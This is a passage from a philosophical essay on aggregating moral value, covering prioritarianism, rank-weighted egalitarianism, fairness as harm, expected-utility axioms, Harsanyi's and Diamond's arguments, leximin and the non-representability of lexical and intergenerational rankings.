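Hurka defends comparative desert with a case in which the state executes all the black murderers who deserve to die but only some of the white ones. The unequal pattern seems bad in itself. Feit and Kershnar reply with a case in which courts execute a higher proportion of good-looking murderers and nobody ever notices. They think this pattern gives much weaker support to abolishing the death penalty, so racism and its effects must explain our reaction to Hurka's case. Their example suggests that racism explains most of that reaction. But if the unnoticed pattern gives even weak support to abolition, comparative desert may also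 explain part of it.

### Priority, equality and rank

We can now set desert aside and suppose that everyone is equally deserving. Prioritarians believe that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, however well off other people are. They add up a function of each person's welfare:

V = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ),

where g always rises, but more and more slowly. (Such a function is called concave.) If g is the square root, raising a person from 0 to 1 adds as much value as raising her from 1 to 4.

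Suppose Alice and Bob can have welfare levels of 2 and 9, or 4 and 5. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of their welfare prefers 2 and 9, since the totals are about 4.41 and 4.24. One who gives more weight to the badly off might use g(w) = −1/(1 + w), which makes the totals about −0.43 and −0.37, so she prefers 4 and 5. Now add a third person, Carol, whose welfare is the same either way. She adds the same amount to both totals, so neither prioritarian changes her ranking.

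An egalitarian might instead take total welfare and subtract a penalty for the gaps between people. Another approach is to order people from worst-off to best-off and give each position a weight. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, include such functions in their survey under the name of weighted rank utilitarianism. With three people and weights of 5, 3 and 1, the function is

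V = 5 × worst-off + 3 × middle + 1 × best-off.

| Carol | Alice and Bob | In order | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 and 9 | 2, 9, 10 | 10 + 27 + 10 = 47 |
| 10 | 4 and 5 | 4, 5, 10 | 20 + 15 + 10 = 45 |
| 0 | 2 and 9 | 0, 2, 9 | 0 + 6 + 9 = 15 |
| 0 | 4 and 5 | 0, 4, 5 | 0 + 12 + 5 = 17 |

If Carol has 10, it is better for Alice to have 2 and Bob 9 than for Alice to have 4 and Bob 5. If Carol has 0, the reverse is true. Carol's welfare does not change within either comparison, but it determines the weights that apply to Alice and Bob. Moving from 2 and 9 to 4 and 5 gives Alice 2 units and takes 4 from Bob, so it is an improvement only if her weight is more than twice his. Their weights are 5 and 3 when Carol is best-off, so the move makes the outcome worse, but they are 3 and 1 when she is worst-off, so it makes the outcome better.

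The ranking is therefore not strongly separable, so no sum of contributions from Alice, Bob and Carol can represent it, whatever scale we use. It is weakly separable, because all the weights are positive and a gain for one person alone always makes the outcome better. It is also continuous, so by Debreu's theorem only the failure of strong separability prevents it from being additive.

This rank-weighted function is also a function with a penalty for gaps. If we add up the gaps between each pair of people, the total is twice the distance from the worst-off to the best-off. Hence

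3 × total welfare − sum of the gaps = 5 × worst-off + 3 × middle + 1 × best-off.

When the three people have 2, 9 and 10, for example, total welfare is 21 and the gaps are 7, 8 and 1. Three times total welfare minus the sum of the gaps is 63 − 16 = 47, as before. An egalitarian who subtracts a third of the sum of the gaps from total welfare therefore ranks outcomes exactly as the weights 5, 3 and 1 do.

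A heavier penalty subtracts the gaps in full from total welfare, which makes the weights 3, 1 and −1. A gain for the best-off person then makes the outcome worse, while a gain for the worst-off person makes it better, so the ranking is no longer weakly separable. This cannot happen when all the weights are positive. A large enough gain for others can outweigh a loss to the worst-off person, however much weight she gets, which is not true of leximin.

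As with the Kantian function, we can write the rank-weighted function as a sum by choosing different respects, here the worst, middle and best positions rather than the people who occupy them. This wouldn't satisfy somebody who thinks that value adds up across lives, because Alice's contribution still depends on whether Carol is above or below her.

### Is unfairness a harm to somebody?

Carol might have lived in ancient Egypt, and it seems odd that historians should have to find out how well her life went before we can decide what is best for Alice and Bob. Derek Parfit makes a similar objection to the view that we should maximise average welfare. A prioritarian never needs to know about Carol. An egalitarian can reply that inequality matters only among people who belong to the same society or live at the same time, but a smaller version of the problem remains if Carol is a neighbour whose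 welfare we cannot change. The egalitarian can also accept the result and say that the pattern really is different when the worst-off person is Carol instead of Alice.

The philosopher John Broome has another solution, which he bases on fairness in his book *Weighing Goods*. He holds that fairness requires people's claims to be satisfied in proportion to their strength, so people with equal claims should have them equally satisfied. When somebody gets less than her fair share, Broome counts the unfairness as a harm to her, in addition to the welfare she misses. He thinks that once we include this harm in how well off each person is, we can value the outcome by adding up what is good for individuals.

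We can apply this to the function with weights 5, 3 and 1. Give each person three times her welfare, and subtract the gaps between her and everyone who has more. (This measure of unfairness is only an illustration.)

| Alice, Bob, Carol | Good of Alice | Good of Bob | Good of Carol | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 9, 10 | 6 − 15 = −9 | 27 − 1 = 26 | 30 | 47 |
| 4, 5, 10 | 12 − 7 = 5 | 15 − 5 = 10 | 30 | 45 |
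| 2, 9, 0 | 6 − 7 = −1 | 27 | 0 − 11 = −11 | 15 |
| 4, 5, 0 | 12 − 1 = 11 | 15 | 0 − 9 = −9 | 17 |

The sums are the same as before, but the example no longer violates separability. Carol has no welfare in either of the last two rows, but she is not equally well off in both, because she suffers more unfairness when Alice and Bob have 2 and 9 than when they have 4 and 5. We therefore cannot treat the two outcomes as alike for her.

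Wu (2022) defends Broome's claim about proportionate satisfaction and argues that it is compatible with understanding fairness as comparative desert. If so, we can treat comparative desert the same way. In the earlier example, when Bob has 15 and Alice has 10, we can count the penalty of 10 as a harm to Alice. The value of the outcome is then the sum of what is good for Alice and what is good for Bob.

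The arithmetic alone proves little, because the sums would still be 47, 45, 15 and 17 if we assigned each gap to the person who has more, or assigned every gap to Carol. Broome needs a reason to think that the disadvantaged person suffers the harm, and he has one when people have claims. If a parent gives one child a smaller share of an inheritance for no good reason, the parent treats that child unfairly, and it makes sense to say that this is bad for her even if she never finds out.

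Larry Temkin thinks that inequality can make an outcome worse without being worse for anybody. On his view, undeserved inequality is bad because it is comparatively unfair, which is a matter of how people's lives compare. In *Egalitarianism Defended*, he questions the wide person-affecting principle, which ties the value of outcomes to what is better or worse for people. He also questions the levelling-down objection, which assumes that nothing can be good about a change that benefits no one. Temkin can grant that levelling down is usually worse on the whole, since equality is only one of the things that matter.

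Desert gives him a strong example. Suppose the worst sinners have happier lives than the saints, and we could prevent this only by making the sinners less happy, with no benefit to anyone else. Many people think the change would be an improvement in at least one respect. If they are right, an outcome can be better in some respect even if it is better for nobody.

The two saints on their islands show how the positions differ. When Sebastian loses part of his hand to an infection, a prioritarian sees only a loss. If Thomas is harmed whenever he has less than an equally deserving person, the infection benefits Thomas, which is hard to believe, since he knows nothing about it and his life feels just the same. Broome can avoid this conclusion by denying that Thomas has a claim, since nobody on the islands is distributing anything. But then the inequality is not unfair, and so on Broome's account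 it is not bad. Anyone who still thinks it is bad has to agree with Temkin that its badness belongs to the distribution.

Temkin's position is compatible with a utility function, but not with one that sums what is good for each person. He could accept the 47, 45, 15 and 17 in the last column of the table and deny that these numbers can be divided among Alice, Bob and Carol. His view that inequality is essentially comparative is distinct from his more radical arguments that betterness can run in cycles. With the weights 5, 3 and 1, every comparison agrees with the order of the numbers, so no cycle can arise.

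## What happens to non-additive values when outcomes are uncertain?

Like the other functions so far, the rank-weighted function assigns values to outcomes, but an agent rarely knows which outcome her act will have. She has to choose between prospects, each of which assigns probabilities to several possible outcomes. This was already a problem for the Kantian, because two functions that rank the four outcomes in the same order can imply different answers about whether to benefit someone who may or may not be virtuous. Before we rank prospects by average value, we need to know which function to average and whether we should average at all.

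### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed which rankings of prospects have the expectational form. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms, which we can apply to moral value. The first two are completeness and transitivity, now for prospects instead of outcomes. The other two concern any prospects X, Y and Z:

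- Independence: if X is better than Y, then a chance of X and otherwise Z is better than the same chance of Y and otherwise Z.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

A view on which no amount of happiness could justify even the slightest risk of a killing violates continuity. We also need to assume that when a gamble's prizes are themselves gambles, only the overall probabilities of the final outcomes matter.

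According to the theorem, a ranking of prospects satisfies the axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the better prospect always has the higher value of

U = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, and so on. We can choose only the unit and the zero of u.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find each outcome's utility by comparing it with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. In the Kantian example, let "virtuous and happy" have utility 1 and "vicious and happy" utility 0. If "virtuous and unhappy" is exactly as good as a 2/3 chance of the best outcome and a 1/3 chance of the worst, its utility is 2/3. Suppose the same method gives "vicious and unhappy" utility 1/3. Now take an even chance of these two middle outcomes. Independence lets us replace each of them with the gamble that is equally good. The total chance of the best outcome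 is then 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2, so the even chance has utility 1/2, the average of 2/3 and 1/3.

The utilities 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 are the old values 3, 1, −1 and −3 with a new unit and zero point. A Kantian who wants to raise the top value from 3 to 10 must judge that "virtuous and unhappy" is only as good as a 4/13 chance of the best outcome. So her view about gambles determines which numbers she should use. Riedener (2021) points out in *Uncertain Values* that we do not understand the claim that saving one person is 3.7 times as good as saving another until somebody explains it. Gambles provide one way to explain such comparisons of differences in value. If the Kantian is indifferent at a chance of 2/3, the step from the worst outcome to "virtuous and unhappy" is twice as large as the step from there to the best.

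### Adding across possibilities

Expected utility can accommodate non-additive values. It is a sum whose terms belong to different possible outcomes, only one of which will happen, and the function u can contain any interaction between the features of a single outcome.

The independence axiom resembles monotonicity, the condition that Chisholm's paintings and music violate, and is easily confused with it. Painting a (worth 5) was better than music b (worth 4), but adding a similar painting c to each reversed the order. Independence concerns prospects in which a coin toss decides whether a person contemplates a or c, or whether they experience b or c. Variety makes no difference here because only one of the two experiences will occur. An even chance of a or c is worth 5, and an even chance of b or c is worth 4.5, so a keeps its advantage over b.

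The axioms even give us a way to detect interactions. Consider two coins, with the Kantian values in brackets:

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching coin | virtuous and happy (3) | vicious and unhappy (−1) | 1 |
| Mismatching coin | virtuous and unhappy (1) | vicious and happy (−3) | −1 |

Both coins give an even chance of virtue and an even chance of happiness. If value were the sum of a contribution from virtue and one from happiness, the two coins would have the same average value. The Kantian prefers the matching coin because she cares about how virtue and happiness go together.

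We can apply the same test to the earlier example, where it was unclear whether the interaction was only an effect of the scale. There, the value of a life was its length multiplied by its quality, and taking logarithms turned the product into a sum. Suppose one coin gives either 20 years at quality 6 or 10 years at quality 2, and another gives either 20 years at quality 2 or 10 years at quality 6. If we average the products, the first coin is worth (120 + 20)/2 = 70 and the second is worth (40 + 60)/2 = 50. If we average the logarithms, the coins tie. Someone who prefers the first coin therefore can't be using the logarithms, and length and quality do interact on her scale.

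### Harsanyi's theorem

Preferring that happiness and virtue go together seems harmless, but preferring that two people's levels of welfare go together conflicts with a principle that many find compelling.

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed that each individual's ranking of prospects satisfies the axioms of expected utility, and that the social ranking does too. He added that society respects unanimity about prospects. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state this last assumption as the ex-ante Pareto principle: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good, and if it is also better for someone, it is better. ("Ex ante" means before the uncertainty is resolved.) It follows that social value is a weighted sum of individual utilities,

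W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ,

where the weights are positive.

The proof is short for two people, Ann and Bob. Each person's utility runs from 0 to 1, and W(x, y) is the social value when Ann has utility x and Bob has utility y. Let W(0, 0) = 0.

1. Compare an even chance of (x, y) or (0, 0) with an even chance of (x, 0) or (0, y). Ann has an even chance of x or 0 in both prospects, and Bob has an even chance of y or 0. The prospects are equally good for each of them, so they are equally good.
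2. Since society also averages, half of W(x, y) equals half of W(x, 0) plus half of W(0, y). Therefore W(x, y) = W(x, 0) + W(0, y).
3. For Ann, utility x is as good as a chance x of utility 1 and otherwise 0. If Bob stays at 0, society has to agree with her, so W(x, 0) = x × W(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Bob.
4. So W(x, y) = ax + by, where a is W(1, 0) and b is W(0, 1).

The proof assumes that any level for Ann can occur with any level for Bob. The first step excludes interactions between people, because it makes society indifferent to whether Ann and Bob are lucky together or one is lucky when the other is unlucky.

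The theorem alone does not establish utilitarianism. If we can compare people's welfare, and it makes no difference who has which level, then everyone's utility must count equally. But, as Amartya Sen objected, utility here is whatever number correctly ranks a person's gambles, and it may not be proportional to her welfare. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of her welfare. Two people with 5 units each then have a total utility of about 4.47, and if one has 10 and the other nothing, the total is about 3.16. Society prefers the equal division although total welfare is the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem ties our attitude to inequality to our attitude to risk, so utilitarianism follows if people should be neutral about risks to their own welfare, and prioritarianism follows if they should be cautious.

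A prioritarian cannot adopt one attitude to risk for individuals and another for society without violating the ex-ante Pareto principle, even when only one person is affected. Suppose a gamble's value for a person is her average welfare, but its social value is the average square root of her welfare. An even chance of 9 or 0 has an average of 4.5, so it is better for her than a certain 4. But the average square root is 1.5 for the gamble and 2 for the certain 4, so the certain 4 is socially better.

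### The price of caring about the worst-off

An egalitarian might value an outcome by the welfare of the worse-off person, so that u = min(w₁, w₂). Suppose again that a gamble is as good for a person as its average welfare. Consider a gamble on a fair coin that gives two people welfare levels of either (4, 0) or (0, 4). Each person's average welfare is 2, so the gamble is better for both of them than a certain (1, 1). But the worse-off person has 0 however the coin lands, so the gamble's expected value is 0, which is lower than the certain outcome's value of 1.

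This ranking satisfies all four axioms but violates ex-ante Pareto. The conflict remains even if we give the better-off person some weight. If we multiply the lower level by 3 and add the higher one, the coin is worth 4 and (1.5, 1.5) for certain is worth 6, though both people still prefer the coin.

The egalitarian can reply that if she could see how the coin had landed, she would choose the certain (1, 1) either way. She already knows that using the coin will leave someone with nothing, and it is hard to see why not knowing who it will be should change her choice. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers who reject ex-ante Pareto for uncertain prospects but accept it for certain outcomes.

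However, both people know as much about the coin as she does, and she is refusing them a gamble that each has good reason to want. Her refusal does protect whoever would lose the toss, who gets 1 instead of 0. She does not object to risk itself. If the coin gave (4, 4) or (0, 0), she would value it at 2 and agree with both people that it is better than (1, 1). The prioritarian who forbids a lone individual to take a good gamble has a weaker defence, because the gamble affects nobody else's welfare.

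### Diamond's case

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a comment on Harsanyi's paper, the economist Peter Diamond argued that society should sometimes reject independence. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) gives a version of his argument in which a doctor has one kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally from it and have waited equally long. It would be equally good for either to get the kidney, but many people think it better to toss a coin than simply to give it to patient 1.

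| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss | patient 1 gets it | patient 2 gets it |
| Direct gift | patient 1 gets it | patient 1 gets it |

Let A be the outcome in which patient 1 gets the kidney, B the one in which patient 2 gets it, and T the toss, which is an even chance of A or B. Suppose T is better than both A and B.

1. Since T is better than A, independence implies that an even chance of T or B is better than an even chance of A or B, which is just T.
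2. Since T is better than B, independence implies that an even chance of T or T, which is again just T, is better than an even chance of T or B.

If T, a fair coin toss between A and B, is better than either one, independence implies that an even chance of T or B is both better and worse than T. So anyone who prefers the toss must reject independence, at least if A and B describe the outcomes completely.

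Preferring the coin toss to the direct gift also conflicts with State Dominance, a weaker condition than averaging that Bradley and Stefánsson discuss. It implies that two prospects are equally good if their outcomes are equally good however the uncertainty turns out. The toss and the direct gift have the same outcome if the coin lands heads and equally good outcomes if it lands tails, so the condition makes them equally good. A doctor who judged every prospect by its worst possible outcome would also have to be indifferent between them, even though she would not be averaging. The same is true of any view that first values each outcome without regard to how likely it is and then combines those values.

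None of this prevents a function from representing the preference for the toss. We can calculate each person's expected welfare and take the lower of the two:

L = min(expected w₁, expected w₂).

If the kidney is worth 4 units of welfare, the toss is the coin between (4, 0) and (0, 4) from before.

| Prospect | Expected value of the lower welfare | Lower of the two expected welfares (L) |
|---|---|---|
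| Coin between (4, 0) and (0, 4) | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) for certain | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 0) for certain | 0 | 0 |

L gives every prospect a number, so the ranking it represents is complete and transitive. This ranking places the toss above the direct gift and, like both people's rankings, places the coin above (1, 1). When outcomes are certain, L is min(w₁, w₂), the function we began with. Only the expectational form fails, since the value of the toss is not the average of the values of its two outcomes.

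The preference for equal chances extends beyond cases with a single indivisible good. Stefánsson, in *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances*, argues that, other things being equal, it is better to increase the survival chance of the person who is more likely to die. On this view, if Ann has a 20% chance of surviving and Bob an 80% chance, it is better to add ten percentage points to Ann's chance than to Bob's, even though the expected number of survivors is 1.1 either way. Stefánsson argues that standard forms of prioritarianism and rank-dependent egalitarianism cannot support this judgement because they apply their formulas to final outcomes. L can support it, because the lower chance rises to 30% only if we help Ann.

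Strangely, a doctor who applied L again after each toss would never stop tossing. Suppose the coin lands heads. Giving the kidney to patient 1 is now a certain (4, 0), which is worth 0 under L, while another toss would be worth 2. The obvious reply is that patient 2 has already had her chance. That reply implies that the final outcome is better because of how it came about, so perhaps the doctor should have included the toss in her description of the outcome from the start.

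### Putting fairness into the outcome

Broome begins his reply to Diamond with the thought that if it matters that patients receive a fair chance, then "patient 1 gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "patient 1 gets the kidney directly" are different outcomes. If we value each outcome of the toss at 4 and subtract 1 from the outcome of the direct gift for unfairness, the toss has an expected value of 4 and the gift has an expected value of 3. Neither independence nor State Dominance rules out this ranking, because an even chance of the two fair outcomes no longer has to be as good as the unfair one. If we treat the unfairness as a harm to patient 2, social value can remain a sum of what is good for each patient.

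This description is natural, and it fits the definition of an outcome, which includes everything that matters morally. But Bradley and Stefánsson ask whether we can apply it without contradiction. The theorem requires a ranking of every gamble between outcomes. One such gamble is an even chance of "patient 1 gets the kidney without a lottery" and "patient 2 gets the kidney without a lottery", which looks like a lottery for the kidney. Perhaps chance could decide which of two officials is on duty, each biased towards a different patient. It is unclear, however, whether the patients would then have had the sort of chance that fairness demands, and the gamble's value depends on this.

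A more general objection is that unlimited redescription would leave the axioms without content, because no preference between the original prospects could conflict with the expectational form. For any ranking of prospects that has a utility function, such as L, we can add to the description of each outcome the prospect it resulted from, and give the outcome the value that L assigns to that prospect. Both outcomes of the toss are then worth 2, so their average is 2. The same method works for a doctor who dislikes tosses, or whose preference about them depends on something arbitrary, such as the day of the week. This resembles Dietrich and List's result that a ranking can reproduce any verdicts about permissible choices if each option includes its whole context.

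A defender of Broome needs to say which differences between outcomes count. They could distinguish two outcomes only when there is a moral reason to prefer one. Fairness would then count, because a patient whom the doctor passes over without a lottery has a complaint that the loser of a fair toss does not have. A difference in the day of the week would not. The axioms then have content again, but we can no longer use them as a neutral test of moral views, because we have to settle whether fairness matters before we can tell whether the doctor violates them.

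### Valuing chances directly

Some philosophers would rather change the theory than redescribe the outcomes. *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism* (Stefánsson 2015) develops a decision theory in which the value of what happens can depend on what could have happened. The loser of a fair toss could have received the kidney, which may make her loss less bad.

In *How valuable are chances?*, Stefansson and Bradley (2015) examine the opposing principle that, once we know whether something happened, its earlier chance of happening should make no practical difference to us. They call this Chance Neutrality and prove that, together with the Principal Principle (roughly, that we should be as confident of something as its known chance warrants), it implies the linear treatment of chances at the centre of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. They accept the Principal Principle but deny that rationality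 requires linearity, so they also deny that it requires Chance Neutrality.

We might instead explain the preference for the toss by what a chance is worth to each patient. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that a half chance of a kidney may be worth more than half as much as the kidney itself. If the kidney is worth 1 to each patient and a half chance is worth 0.6, the toss gives the patients a total of 1.2 and the direct gift gives them 1. A social planner can prefer the toss because its total is greater.

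This seems to make fairness depend on the wrong thing. If the patients disliked risk and a half chance were worth only 0.4 to each, the toss would provide a total of 0.8, and a planner who maximised the total would give the kidney to patient 1 without a lottery. Yet patient 2 would have the same complaint as before. Bradley and Stefánsson find a related problem in rank-dependent theories, in which an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks among the possible outcomes. Under these theories, the toss is better only on rather special assumptions about how the planner's attitudes relate to the patients'. Bradley and Stefánsson prefer a theory in which people and planners can value chances themselves. Under such a theory, a planner can prefer the toss out of a concern for equality, whatever the patients think about risk.

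### Which moral theories fit the expectational form?

Oddie and Milne (1991), in *Act and value*, take up the general question of whether expected value can represent moral theories. To make the question precise, we can use the formula that appears in Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, for the expected moral value of an act A:

EMV(A) = P(O₁ | A)V(O₁) + P(O₂ | A)V(O₂) + …,

where P(O₁ | A) is the probability of outcome O₁ if the agent does A. Suppose a moral theory ranks a finite number of acts completely and transitively, and the probabilities are fixed. We want to find values for the outcomes that put the acts in the same order.

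We can give the acts any numbers that match their ranking, then try to solve for V. Each act provides one linear equation, in which the outcome values are the unknowns. If no act's list of probabilities is a weighted combination of the other acts' lists (with negative weights allowed), the equations always have a solution, whichever theory ranked the acts.

Diamond's case does not meet this condition. If we recognise only A and B as outcomes, a direct gift to patient 1 has the probabilities (1, 0), a direct gift to patient 2 has (0, 1), and the toss has (1/2, 1/2). The last list is the average of the other two, so the expected value of the toss must be the average of the values of the gifts. If we distinguish the outcomes of a toss from those of a gift, there are four outcomes and the lists become (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2). None is a combination of the others, so we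 can represent either a preference for the toss or a preference against it.

A solution for a fixed list of acts is much weaker than the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which gives anyone whose ranking satisfies the four axioms a single function for every prospect. With a fixed list, the old outcome values may misrank a new option, and we may have to solve the equations again.

Hedden denies that all moral theories fit one framework of maximising expected value. One of his examples is a theory that distinguishes acts that go beyond the call of duty from those that are merely permissible. Suppose it is permissible to give a day's wages to charity, and better, though not required, to give a week's. If the permissible acts are those with the highest expected value, both gifts must have the same expected value, and then neither can be better. If we instead give the larger gift a higher value,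 we need a rule other than maximisation to count the smaller one as permissible.

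## Which complete moral rankings have no utility function?

Some complete and transitive rankings have no utility function, additive or not, because they violate the countability condition. In the best-known examples, one value takes absolute precedence over another. A utility function may still represent a theory's ranking of outcomes even if the theory does not require maximising expected value.

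### One value before another

Suppose two things matter, how free the world is from suffering and how much beauty it contains, and each can take any real value. On a view that gives freedom from suffering lexical priority over beauty, the outcome with less suffering is always better, and beauty matters only when two outcomes contain equal suffering. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letters and use the second letters only to break ties.

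Let (x, y) be an outcome with freedom from suffering x and beauty y. Dean gives a short proof that no utility function u represents this ranking:

1. Take any level a of freedom from suffering. Since (a, 2) is better than (a, 1), u(a, 2) is greater than u(a, 1), and there is an interval between the two numbers.
2. If b is greater than a, then (b, 1) is better than (a, 2), so u(b, 1) is greater than u(a, 2). The interval for b therefore lies wholly above the interval for a.
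3. Every interval contains a fraction. Since no two intervals overlap, different levels have different fractions.
4. There are uncountably many levels but only countably many fractions, so u cannot exist.

In *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences*, Shi, Wang and Zhang (2020) trace the result to a 1954 paper by Debreu.

We can also show the problem by squeezing all the numbers into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order. Fewer than ten of the intervals can then be longer than 1/10, fewer than a hundred can be longer than 1/100, and so on. Every interval appears in this series, so we could list them all, and there would be too few for all the levels of suffering.

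The proof does not assume that u is additive or continuous, so a more complicated function would not represent the ranking either. It uses only two levels of beauty, so the ranking would have no utility function even if beauty were either present or absent. The higher value, however, must have uncountably many levels.

Someone who accepts an absolute prohibition on killing thinks that no benefit can justify a killing, so she puts avoiding killings before increasing welfare. The proof does not apply to her ranking of outcomes, because killings come in whole numbers. It does apply if she ranks acts first by the probability that they will kill somebody and then by expected welfare, because a probability can be any real number from 0 to 1 and each one would need its own interval of utilities.

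Carlson argues that a plausible theory of value should allow for goods that no number of certain lesser goods can outweigh, which he calls "non-trade-off". For example, perhaps no number of mild pleasures outweighs a deep friendship. This conflicts with measuring value by adding up the values of joined things. If each pleasure is worth 1 and the friendship is worth a million, a million and one pleasures are worth more than the friendship. Carlson doubts that organic unities can reasonably explain non-trade-off. He thinks we can reconcile non-trade-off with additivity only by giving up some traditional claims about intrinsic value.

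But a ranking in which no number of pleasures outweighs a friendship can still have a utility function. If friendships and pleasures come in whole numbers, we can list all the combinations, and any complete and transitive ranking of a list has a utility function. Debreu's argument requires a stronger view, such as that friendships can be deeper by any real amount and the slightest increase in depth outweighs any number of pleasures. Someone can easily believe that pleasures never outweigh a friendship without holding this stronger view.

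### Leximin and other tie-breakers

Leximin ranks distributions by the welfare of the worst-off person, then breaks ties by the welfare of the second worst-off, and so on. With two people, (a, a + 1) is better than (a, a), because the worst-off person has a in both and the other person has more in the first. A utility function must therefore give (a, a + 1) a higher number than (a, a), which leaves an interval between the two numbers. If b is above a, (b, b) is better than (a, a + 1), because its worst-off person has more, so the interval for b lies above the interval for a. If welfare can be any real number, there must be a separate interval for each real number, and each interval must contain a different fraction. There are again too few fractions, so no utility function can represent leximin.

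If we drop the tie-breaker and rank distributions only by the worst-off person, the lower of the two welfare levels is a utility function. Rank-weighted views that give most weight to the worst-off also have one. Leximin has none because, under it, no gain to the better-off person can outweigh a loss to the worse-off person, but such a gain still makes a distribution better when the worse-off person loses nothing.

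*On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences* (Banerjee 2018) proves a more general result about rankings that compare pairs by one function, f, and break ties by another, g. In leximin, f is the lower welfare level and g is the higher one. No utility function represents such a ranking if two conditions hold. First, f must assign different values to any two distributions that each give everyone the same welfare, such as (3, 3) and (4, 4). Second, for uncountably many levels r, some other distribution must have the same f value as (r, r) but a different g value.

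In one of Banerjee's examples, f is the sum of the two numbers and g is their product divided by their sum. If the numbers are welfare levels, this is the ranking of a utilitarian who uses equality to break ties. She prefers (5, 5) to (4, 6) because both have a total of 10, but g is 2.5 for the first and 2.4 for the second. Her view is far less extreme than leximin, but it still has no utility function. She could get one by adding a hundredth of g to the total, but she would then prefer (5, 5) to (4, 6.0005) even though the second has the larger total, so equality would no longer be only a tie-breaker.

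Leximin has implications that many people reject. Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa (2026), in *Lexitarian Population Ethics*, imagine that the poorest person lives on 400 grams of rice a day. Under leximin, no amount of food for millions of others would justify reducing this to 390 grams. This is an objection to leximin's priorities, and it would be just as strong if rice came only in whole grams, in which case leximin could have a utility function.

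### Infinitely many generations

Economists use the same method of proof for a different problem, how to compare futures in which one generation follows another without end. Two requirements on such comparisons seem modest:

- Impartiality: exchanging the welfare levels of two generations makes a future neither better nor worse.
- Sensitivity: if at least one generation is better off and none is worse off, the future is better. (Economists call this the Pareto condition.)

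According to Zame's *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (2007), Diamond showed in 1965 that no complete and transitive ranking satisfying both requirements can be continuous, if we measure the distance between two futures by the largest difference they make to any generation. This left open whether such a ranking could have a discontinuous utility function. Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, proved that no such ranking has a utility function, continuous or not.

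We can prove this even if each generation's welfare is either 0 or 1:

1. Assign each generation a different fraction between 0 and 1, using all the fractions.
2. For each real number p between 0 and 1, let X(p) be the future in which the generations with fractions below p have welfare 1 and the others have 0. Let X⁺(p) be the same future with one more generation raised from 0 to 1. By sensitivity, X⁺(p) is better than X(p).
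3. Let q be greater than p. Infinitely many generations have fractions from p up to q, and all of these have welfare 0 in X(p) and 1 in X(q). If the extra generation in X⁺(p) is not one of them, exchange its welfare with that of a generation that is. By impartiality, the result is exactly as good as X⁺(p). But X(q) is at least as good for every generation and better for infinitely many. So X(q) is better than X⁺(p).
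4. The numbers for X(p) and X⁺(p) therefore have an interval between them, and the interval for q lies above the interval for p. There are uncountably many values of p, so there are too few fractions for all the intervals.

This proof uses only two levels of welfare. The uncountably many levels of value come from the patterns these two levels can form across an endless series of generations. For finitely many generations, total welfare is a utility function that satisfies both requirements.

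A utility function can also satisfy either requirement without the other. A sum that counts each generation's welfare half as much as the previous generation's rises with every improvement, but it favours people who live earlier. The lowest welfare level of any generation is an impartial measure, but it usually stays the same when a better-off generation gains.

The impossibility does not depend on caring about a gain to a single generation among infinitely many. Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2009), in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*, show that it remains when they replace sensitivity with a condition that need not count gains to only finitely many generations. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), in *On the representation and construction of equitable social welfare orders*, show the same for another variant, upper asymptotic Pareto.

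Whether a utility function exists can depend on which levels of welfare are possible. *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams*, by Dubey and Laguzzi (2020), surveys results about Hammond equity. This principle covers pairs of futures that differ for only two generations, where one gains, the other loses, and the same one is worse off in both futures. It requires the future that is better for the worse-off generation to be at least as good as the other. No utility function satisfies both Hammond equity and sensitivity if there are four or more levels of welfare. If we replace sensitivity with the weaker requirement that a future be better when every generation gains, a utility function exists if and only if every set of possible welfare levels has a lowest member. This is true of the whole numbers from 0 upwards, but not of all the real numbers between 0 and 1.

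### Rankings that nobody can describe

Impartial and sensitive rankings can be complete and transitive, which is consistent with Basu and Mitra's theorem. Zame outlines a 1980 proof by Svensson that such rankings exist. We first call one future better than another if we can rearrange the welfare levels of finitely many generations so that it is at least as good for every generation and better for some. This leaves many pairs unranked, but a general theorem by Szpilrajn guarantees that some complete and transitive ranking agrees with all these comparisons. *Ordering infinite utility streams* (Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura, 2007) shows that such rankings can also satisfy classical equity conditions, such as favouring transfers from better-off to worse-off generations.

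But Szpilrajn's theorem leaves open how the ranking orders the remaining pairs. Its proof uses the axiom of choice, according to which we can select one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even if we have no rule for selecting them. Zame proves that we need something like this axiom. The other standard axioms of set theory do not imply that an impartial and sensitive ranking exists, even if we add dependent choice, a weaker axiom that is enough for nearly all of economics and classical analysis. And even with the axiom of choice, if a formula defines a ranking, we cannot prove that the ranking satisfies both conditions. His results hold even if sensitivity requires a future to be better only when every generation gains, provided that welfare can take any value from 0 to 1.

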